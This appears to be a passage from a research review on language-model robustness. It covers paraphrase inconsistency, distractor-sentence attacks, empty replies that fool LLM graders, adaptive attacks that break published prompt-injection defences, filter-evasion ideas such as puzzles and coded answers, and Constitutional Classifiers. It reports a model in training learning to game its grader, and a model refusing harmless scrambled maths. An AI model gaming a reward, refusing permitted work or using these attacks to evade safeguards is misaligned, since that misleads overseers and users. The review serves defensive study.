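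Larger models did better in these tests, unlike in the Llama 2 results. In the Qwen3 family, the share of GSM8K questions with conflicting results fell with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Letting the models reason at length before answering also made them more accurate and more consistent, though many answers still changed.

The paper also proposes a remedy: the model first writes several paraphrases of the question, then uses all of them to answer. On a set of short factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but some also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. This is probably worse for a user who relies on the answers.

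### Twenty wordings per question

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much larger gaps. The group, at IBM, had one model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, a second discard any version whose correct answer had changed, and a third mark the answers of eight open models. About 20 new versions per problem passed the check. Some changed the style or the order of the information, and others recast the problem for an artist, a chef or a detective. The GSM8K results for four of the models were:

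| Model | Right in every wording | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

Much of Phi-4's fall from 93.4% to 38.2% comes from the number of wordings. A model with an independent 95.3% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 20 right about 38% of the time. Most users of such a model would notice few errors.

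A low rate of faulty rewordings can also affect many problems. If 1% of rewordings changed the correct answer without the checking model noticing, about 18% of problems would have at least one faulty version among 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a model that answered such a version correctly would be marked wrong. Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well their automatic checks agree with people. Their printed example of a failure shows the reworded problem in shortened form, with only questions and none of the measurements. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right to reply that it had too little information. Replacing all three helper models lowered the average share of problems with a lost correct answer from 45.9% to 34.0% but hardly changed the ranking of the tested models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

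The paper concludes that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose far more correct answers than they gain, but a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points and lose up to 95. The stronger models kept a larger share of their correct answers. GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its correct GSM8K answers in at least one wording, and Mistral-7B lost 94%. Read this way, the results agree with those of *Same Question, Different Answers*, where stronger models were also steadier.

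The kinds of rewording that lower accuracy most are largely the same across models. Recasting a problem for a particular profession and reordering its paragraphs were among the most damaging, although neither changes the facts in the problem. Rewordings that shortened or lengthened a problem did more harm than those that kept its length the same. A developer could therefore test a new model on the kinds of rewording that most lowered other models' accuracy.

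### Where the effects have shrunk

Leading commercial models of 2026 can handle distortions much stranger than a paraphrase. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt told the model exactly how to undo each change, except when the change was only a double negation.

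Averaged over the 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Part of the reason is probably unusual tokenization, since some of the changes break words into single letters. But the test also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of its 32,000-token allowance, so some of the loss may come from using up tokens to decode the text rather than from bad mathematics. Even Gemini had trouble with some layouts, scoring 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

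Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak. If so, a defence against disguised harmful requests was also blocking competition mathematics. Few users write questions along the columns of a grid, but those who paste in ciphers, puzzles or damaged text could get the same refusals.

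These results do not show that the leading models are now equally consistent under ordinary paraphrase. The benchmark reports average accuracy for each kind of change, and a model can give conflicting answers without changing its average. The strongest OpenAI model in *Same Question, Different Answers* is GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025.

Irrelevant details remained a problem for longer. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy when the researchers added two details that fitted the story but did not affect the solution. In *DAGGER* (2026), also in Bangla, one small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models that reason before answering lost only 14 to 20 points, but they used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most disruptive details were quantities belonging to other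 people or things in the story. Neither paper shows how much of the weakness is specific to Bangla.

### Medical and other high-stakes advice

Conflicting answers to the same question are more dangerous in medicine than in a mathematics test, because a patient who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor may act on a single answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which studies prompt variations in medicine, recounts an earlier experiment on 11 general classification tasks in which adding white space or a polite phrase changed some of the models' predictions. If a clinic used such a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, an extra space in a message could in principle affect whether the patient gets an appointment.

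Average accuracy would also hide an unequal risk. If a model does worse on misspelt or hesitant messages, the errors will fall mainly on patients who write that way. A benchmark written in fluent, edited English would not reveal this difference.

One possible safeguard is to send uncertain answers to a person. The healthcare paper cites evidence that a model's confidence tends to be higher when its answers are stable across prompts, so low confidence could serve as a warning. But Thakur and colleagues found that rewording also changes answers about which the model was confident, so this check would miss some unstable answers. A service could instead put each question to the model in several wordings and ask a clinician to settle any disagreement. That would take several times as much computation, add to the clinician's work, and still miss mistakes that the model makes in every wording.

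### Irrelevant sentences that cause wrong answers

The distracting details in the Bangla tests were part of each problem's story. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked instead for fixed sentences that could follow any mathematics problem and make a reasoning model fail. Their method, CatAttack, adapts the PAIR loop described in the previous section. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and a judge model compared the answer with the known solution. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The final target, DeepSeek R1, is a slower and more expensive reasoning model, so the researchers searched for attacks on V3 and relied on them transferring to R1.

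V3 originally solved 1,618 of the problems, and the search made it fail on altered versions of 574 of them (35%). Of those altered problems, 114 also made R1 fail. Human readers found that only 60% of these 114 kept their original meaning and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves about 55 genuine failures.

From these the researchers took three sentences that do not refer to the problem: advice to save part of one's income, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a number as the answer. They added each sentence to 225 new problems. R1 got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three sentences added, compared with 1.5% normally. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

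Much of this apparent tripling may come from repetition. If the error rate for a single run is 1.5%, three independent runs of the unaltered problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true rates from repetition alone are probably lower, but three sentences should still have been compared with three attempts at the unaltered problem.

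The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. R1's error rate rose by a factor of 1.7 with the savings advice and 2.0 with the suggested number. If the results table lists the sentences in the order the paper introduces them, the remark about cats left R1's error rate unchanged, although the abstract says this remark more than doubles the chance of an error. The error counts are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

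The sentence suggesting a number is the most convincing case, but it is also the most relevant of the added sentences, and a student in an exam might take such a hint seriously too. In one geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 detected a contradiction in its own calculations, referred to the question's hint of about 175, and answered 175.

Replies also got longer with the added sentences. R1 used more than twice its original number of tokens on 16% of the altered problems, and OpenAI's o1 did so on 10%. The length of a reasoning model's reply varies from run to run, so the sentences may not account for all of the increase. Where the sentences do lengthen replies, an attacker could use them to run up a service's computing bill even if the answers stay correct.

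A later version of the study used 1,000 GSM8K problems, according to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary on a software company's site. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. As with the past-tense requests, fine-tuning on examples helped: some models became more robust to the sentences used in training, but in this case new sentences of the same kind still caused failures.

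### Empty replies that fool automatic graders

Developers also use judge models, here called graders, to train other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained answers a question, the grader compares the answer with a reference solution, and the model gets a reward if the grader answers "yes". Over many rounds, the model learns to write whatever the grader accepts.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), working at Tencent's AI lab, saw such training collapse. The model's answers had shrunk to under 30 tokens and did little more than announce that a solution would follow, yet the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they then tested ten such empty replies on a range of graders. The replies included a blank space, a colon, the word "solution" in several languages, and stock phrases that introduce step-by-step reasoning. The questions came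 from five test sets, three of them mathematical. None of the replies answered the question, so every approval was a false positive. The last two rows of the table show models trained specifically as graders.

| Grader | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
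| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, an earlier trained grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, with the remedy | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives rates of 80% to 90% for a group of models that includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4. In this table, however, only the open models reached such rates. The commercial models stayed below 58%, which is still far too high for a grader that is given the correct answer.

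An ordinary quality check would not have caught the problem, because normal answers contain few blanks and colons. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did (0.88 versus 0.90, corrected for chance). But a model that learns from rewards tries many kinds of reply and repeats those that score well, so it can learn to produce blanks and colons even if nobody intends an attack.

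To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it a wrong answer. They added these to the 160,000 examples that had trained the earlier grader. None of the new examples contained the ten replies used in the test. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader accepted almost none of the empty replies and still agreed with people at 0.90. Most of the improvement over general chat models seems to come from training for grading, because the earlier grader already accepted only 1.1% of the empty replies. The extra examples mainly removed the remaining weaknesses.

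Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt also helped when the grader could judge a response by the reference answer alone. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0%. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where the grader often needs the question to judge the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%. One model is likely to repeat the same mistake across its five verdicts. A grader's verdicts can also change with the wording of its instructions, the subject of *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), so a developer who changes that wording may have to test the grader again.

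A committee of different models offers better protection than a single grader. Maloyan built a search that combines small token changes with paraphrasing to find text that misleads a grader, using only the grader's replies. It succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and attacks found on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. When seven models from different families voted, the success rate fell to 19.3%, though all seven had to grade each answer. In theory, a majority becomes more accurate as members join if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Gemma did not meet the first condition under attack, so Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of the models.

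## Twelve published defences tested again in 2025

Developers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but once they release it, attackers can study it and change their methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences using attacks adapted in this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the twelve.

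### How the twelve defences work

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model gives it more weight, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. RPO adds a protective text that an optimisation program computes, much as GCG computes an adversarial one.

Another three defences change the model through further training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions hidden in the data, as SecAlign does. Circuit breakers, described below, disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful answers.

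Four of the twelve defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Each is a separate classifier that reads a text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. The first three are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives the suspect text to a second model and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model does not repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the text probably caused it rather than the user's request.

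### Results of the new tests

The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning that trains an attacker model, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and attacks written by people. For each defence they chose the kinds that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests and in every case tried against StruQ. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools such as calendars and messaging, the evolutionary search had a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported a rate of 2%.

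The table shows six of the seven other defences tested with the search on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard injection that comes with the benchmark. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 cases. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
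|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a new defence only on that model, with that attack, would have measured a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence worked. On Gemini, four of the six defences made little difference even to the fixed attack.

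Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding instructions protected a model no better than leaving it undefended. This is true of Gemini, but on GPT-5 mini Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, too large a drop to be chance in 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would eliminate this difference. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Hong and colleagues found similar drawbacks in their matched tests of nine defences. Some of those defences occasionally turned a safe reply into a harmful one.

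### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest with 40 challenges, and they defeated every challenge. The search had also attempted 29 of the combinations of task, model and defence that participants faced. It succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded on all 29. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them reached 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search, so the 100% combines the best efforts of many people.

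Success rates per submission were low. Against MELON, they ranged from 0% to 2.4% depending on the model. Some rates were higher with a defence than without one: on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how hard they tried. These rates are therefore a poor way to rank defences. Because a contest is also hard to repeat, *AutoDojo*, a benchmark from 2026, uses an attack program instead of human attackers. It reports success rates of 26% to 31%, depending on how many rounds the program may run.

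### The same mistake in image recognition

Similar tests had already broken defences in image recognition. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed all of them. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they described defences that seemed secure only because they obscured the gradient. If a network rounds its pixel values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel may not change the output at all, so a program that searches by following the gradient has no direction to take. The images that fool the network still exist, and a different search can find them.

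In the notation of the first section, a defence against a list of known attacks raises r(x′) for the variants on that list. Worst-case robustness does not improve if S(x) contains an equally bad variant that is not on the list, and the old test does not cover that variant.

Adversarial training tries to avoid this by computing new attacks throughout training. If θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss when the model should give the reply y, the aim is

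min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner step looks for the worst variant, and the outer step adjusts the weights to handle it. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of change used in the inner step.

The inner step, finding an attack, is much harder for language models. Programs that need little compute find adversarial images better than people do, but no program yet finds adversarial prompts as reliably, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026) reports that, in most configurations, an adaptive attack program run against one recent defence never received a signal it could learn from. The paper does not count this as a success and limits its claims to static attacks.

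### Training that changes the model's internal activity

R2D2, the model that did worst in the past-tense tests, came from adversarial training with GCG suffixes in the inner step. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, need no attacks during training. They target the activity that produces a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a text and h those of the model in training. The loss is

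on harmful text: max(0, cosine of the angle between h and h₀)
on harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

The first part pushes the activations behind harmful answers until they are at right angles to the original ones. The second keeps everything else as it was. If an attack gets past the initial refusal, the model should produce incoherent text or a late refusal.

Latent adversarial training keeps the inner attack but moves it inside the network. In the version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, a program does not search for words. It adds a small list of numbers δ to the activations, choosing the δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ most likely, and the model then learns to give the refusal y in spite of it. If f is the part of the network before the change and g the part after it, the two steps are

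attack: choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)
training: adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The gradient works well on activations because they can change by any small amount, whereas a token can only be swapped for another. On Llama 2, the method needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as R2D2's training.

Both papers tested computed suffixes (GCG) and requests reworded by another model (PAIR). The last two rows come from the second paper, which used a different judge and different requests, so only comparisons within each pair or group are fair.

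| Model and training | Computed suffixes | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 88.7% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B, R2D2 | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 11.2% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 44.5% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary (second paper) | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 0.9% | 3.3% |

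R2D2 also resisted some attacks it had not trained on. Handwritten jailbreaks, for example, worked 14.2% of the time on R2D2, compared with 77.4% on the ordinary Mistral model. But it remained weak against reworded requests. The two newer methods did better against rewording, but they too helped more against exact strings, cutting the success of computed suffixes by a factor of 8 to 22 and that of reworded requests by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The side effects were small. Latent adversarial training lowered Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, and circuit breakers hardly changed test scores.

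These gains were against attacks that took no account of the defence. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% success rate by changing the numbers that represent the input tokens. The original paper had reported 9.6% and 15.7% for that type of attack on its two models. Chat service users can't enter such numbers, and Schwinn noted that the result might not apply to ordinary prompts. The 2025 retest showed that plain-text attacks also work. Best-of-N sampling had already got a model with circuit breakers to answer about half of the requests.

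OpenAI has since applied adversarial training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned by playing against defender models, and reports that training against it made GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection. The attacker was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so the protection may be weaker against those.

### What a certificate guarantees

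Certification evaluates a defence with a proof instead of a search for attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few certificates for language models. Its procedure, erase-and-check, removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It gives the full prompt and every shortened version to a safety filter, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

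Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a forbidden request P, and d is 20. The fifteenth shortened version is P itself. For any suffix α of at most d tokens, therefore,

if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α

This guarantee holds for every possible suffix, including ones nobody has computed yet, but it depends on how well the filter detects harmful requests without a suffix. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92%, because it detected 92% of the harmful requests when they had no suffix. A small classifier trained for the purpose detected all of them. The procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

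Erasing tokens can also create false positives. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant "How does the novel end its first chapter?", erasing the last few leaves "How does the novel end", which is the forbidden question. Kumar and colleagues trained their classifier on shortened harmless prompts to reduce such errors.

The number of checks grows quickly as the defence covers more kinds of insertion. Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker may scatter three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the program has to check 166,751 versions.

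The guarantee does not cover paraphrases. A request reworded in the past tense or in verse does not contain the original request, so erasing tokens cannot recover P. The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. A certificate for paraphrases would need a definition of S(x) that a program could check, which nobody has.

### Proofs that defences must fail

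Other researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that some attack always exists. Yotam Wolf and others argued in 2023 that training that only makes a behaviour rare cannot prevent it. In their mathematical framework, a language model acts like a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, and the prompt shifts the odds between them. If the odds of the bad component start at one to a million and each suitable sentence doubles them, they are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences.

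The argument assumes that real models resemble such a mixture, that further sentences keep shifting the odds, and that training never removes the bad component completely. A limit on prompt length can also stop the attack. The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove related results for filters. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. If a forbidden request is inside such a puzzle, a large model can solve it and answer, while a much faster filter cannot tell the puzzle from harmless text. The proof needs several assumptions:

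- the puzzles have no shortcut, which cryptographers believe but have not proved
- the filter uses much less computation than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights
- harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle among them
- the model solves the puzzle and obeys what it finds

The last is the most doubtful. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this but admit that its behaviour is contrived. Milder cases do occur in real models. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64 that GPT-3.5 mostly could not, so a filter as weak as GPT-3.5 might have let them through.

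A second theorem covers filters that check the output, even ones with more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan. The authors agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they do not show how often a particular filter will fail with a particular model.

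### Are the adaptive tests too severe?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and test whether a defence can be broken, however much effort that takes. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These low counts weaken a reply a company might make, that no defence survives an unlimited attacker and that most real attackers give up early.

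A better objection is that the search used feedback that a real attacker may not have. It received the agent's responses and, for the filters, a confidence score. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually cannot see how a stranger's agent responds to it. They could still practise on their own account with the same product, though they would not see a private filter's scores.

Some of the defences made attacks take more queries. PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46 for Gemini, and MELON raised it from 58 to 110 for GPT-5 mini. Combining imperfect defences can help less than their separate miss rates suggest. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that pass both, so the combined rate can be much closer to 10%. Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several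 filters, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that commit an agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit fewer tasks.

The idea comes from an older problem, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this does not work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data and models follow instructions wherever they appear.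 The alternative is to surround the model with conventional software that tracks where information came from or checks every action against a fixed policy.

Such software could prevent the bookshop assistant from sending a customer's address to a stranger, even if a malicious review had led the model to try. It would not prevent the assistant from recommending the reviewer's own book, because that harm comes from the answer rather than an action. It also fails if a user pastes in malicious text that the software treats as the user's own words.

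Narisetty and colleagues report that one such system, Progent, had cut injection success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Another, CaMeL, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and allowed no injections of the kind it covers. Those tests were static, so the group tried an adaptive attack on Progent with a small Qwen model. Progent lowered the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The group calls this a single small data point because it used one handwritten attack on a weak model.

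*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it. This result does not extend to output checks in general, because a known secret is much easier to detect than harmful advice.

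### Prompt injection in agents, 2025 to 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts.

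The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from a Qwen model worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

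Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers have to guess both, but they can also keep trying. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an adaptive attacker targeting Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

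According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The group, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes. They switched off Google's external defences for the test. They also chose harmless actions as targets, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutor, so that a model could not block the attack just by detecting a dangerous request.

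Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% when it had 320. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in 1%. The attacking agents in those tests also ran on Argon. When they ran on any of three earlier Gemini models, with 150 queries, Argon had resisted in every scenario, so a test with any one of those models would have made it look completely secure.

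## Separate filters on input and output: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Several of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke were small models trained on collections of known attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a description of the content to block. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks what Claude writes. Claude itself stays the same, whereas circuit breakers and adversarial training change the model.

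The system targets universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person who wanted to make such a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of N steps that fails if any step fails. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. An attacker who gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers for the rest completes each step with probability

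0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing ten steps is then 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. For 50 steps it is about 0.0002%, compared with 8%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and leaves out second tries. People can ask again after a failure, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

### From written rules to a filter

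The researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English describing allowed and forbidden content. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explaining common medicines but forbid helping someone obtain or purify restricted chemicals.

A model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. To vary these examples, the researchers translated, reworded and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and they added harmless requests from contractors. The list of allowed content matters because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

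The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to read the whole prompt and judge it. The output classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, because chat services display a reply as the model produces it. After each token t, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

p_t = σ(z_t)

Here z_t is a score calculated from the first t tokens, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If p_t passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. With y = 1 for a harmful reply and y = 0 for a harmless one, the training loss is

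L = λ × L_next-token − Σ_t [ y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t) ]

The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, and the second penalises wrong estimates at every position. During training, the researchers gradually replaced p_t with the highest estimate up to position t. This matches how the service uses the classifier, since one estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

A service could still stop a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts by cutting each one where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of the replies, the part before the cut already contained harmful information.

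### Why this works against rewording and exact strings

An adversarial suffix changes how Claude continues a prompt, but it does not appear in the reply. If the attack works, the reply is an ordinary harmful answer, which the output classifier can detect without any information about the suffix. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that output filtering mitigates, along with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying.

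The same reasoning applies to paraphrase attacks. A request in the past tense or in verse may look innocent, but a reply that gives the attacker what they wanted has to contain the forbidden details. The reworded and translated training examples also prepare the input classifier for requests in unfamiliar forms.

An attacker can still try to make the model disguise its answer. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop assistant to call every character by the name of a fruit. "The pear pushed the plum off the roof" then gives away the novel's ending, but a filter that checks only the reply can't detect the spoiler. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

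Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution on a random sample of prompts from their human tests. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary Claude to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing. They think this is because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters.

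### The tests of early 2025

Anthropic tested several versions, and their results are easy to mix up.

| Version | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% of prompts | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, 23.7% more computation |
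| Public challenge | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, eight questions | One universal jailbreak | Not reported |

Participants who attacked the prototype could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. The better reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, either with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless or with answers that scored well because they were very long. The prototype also refused 44% of its traffic, which no company could accept in a service it sells, so it shows only what is possible when false positives do not matter.

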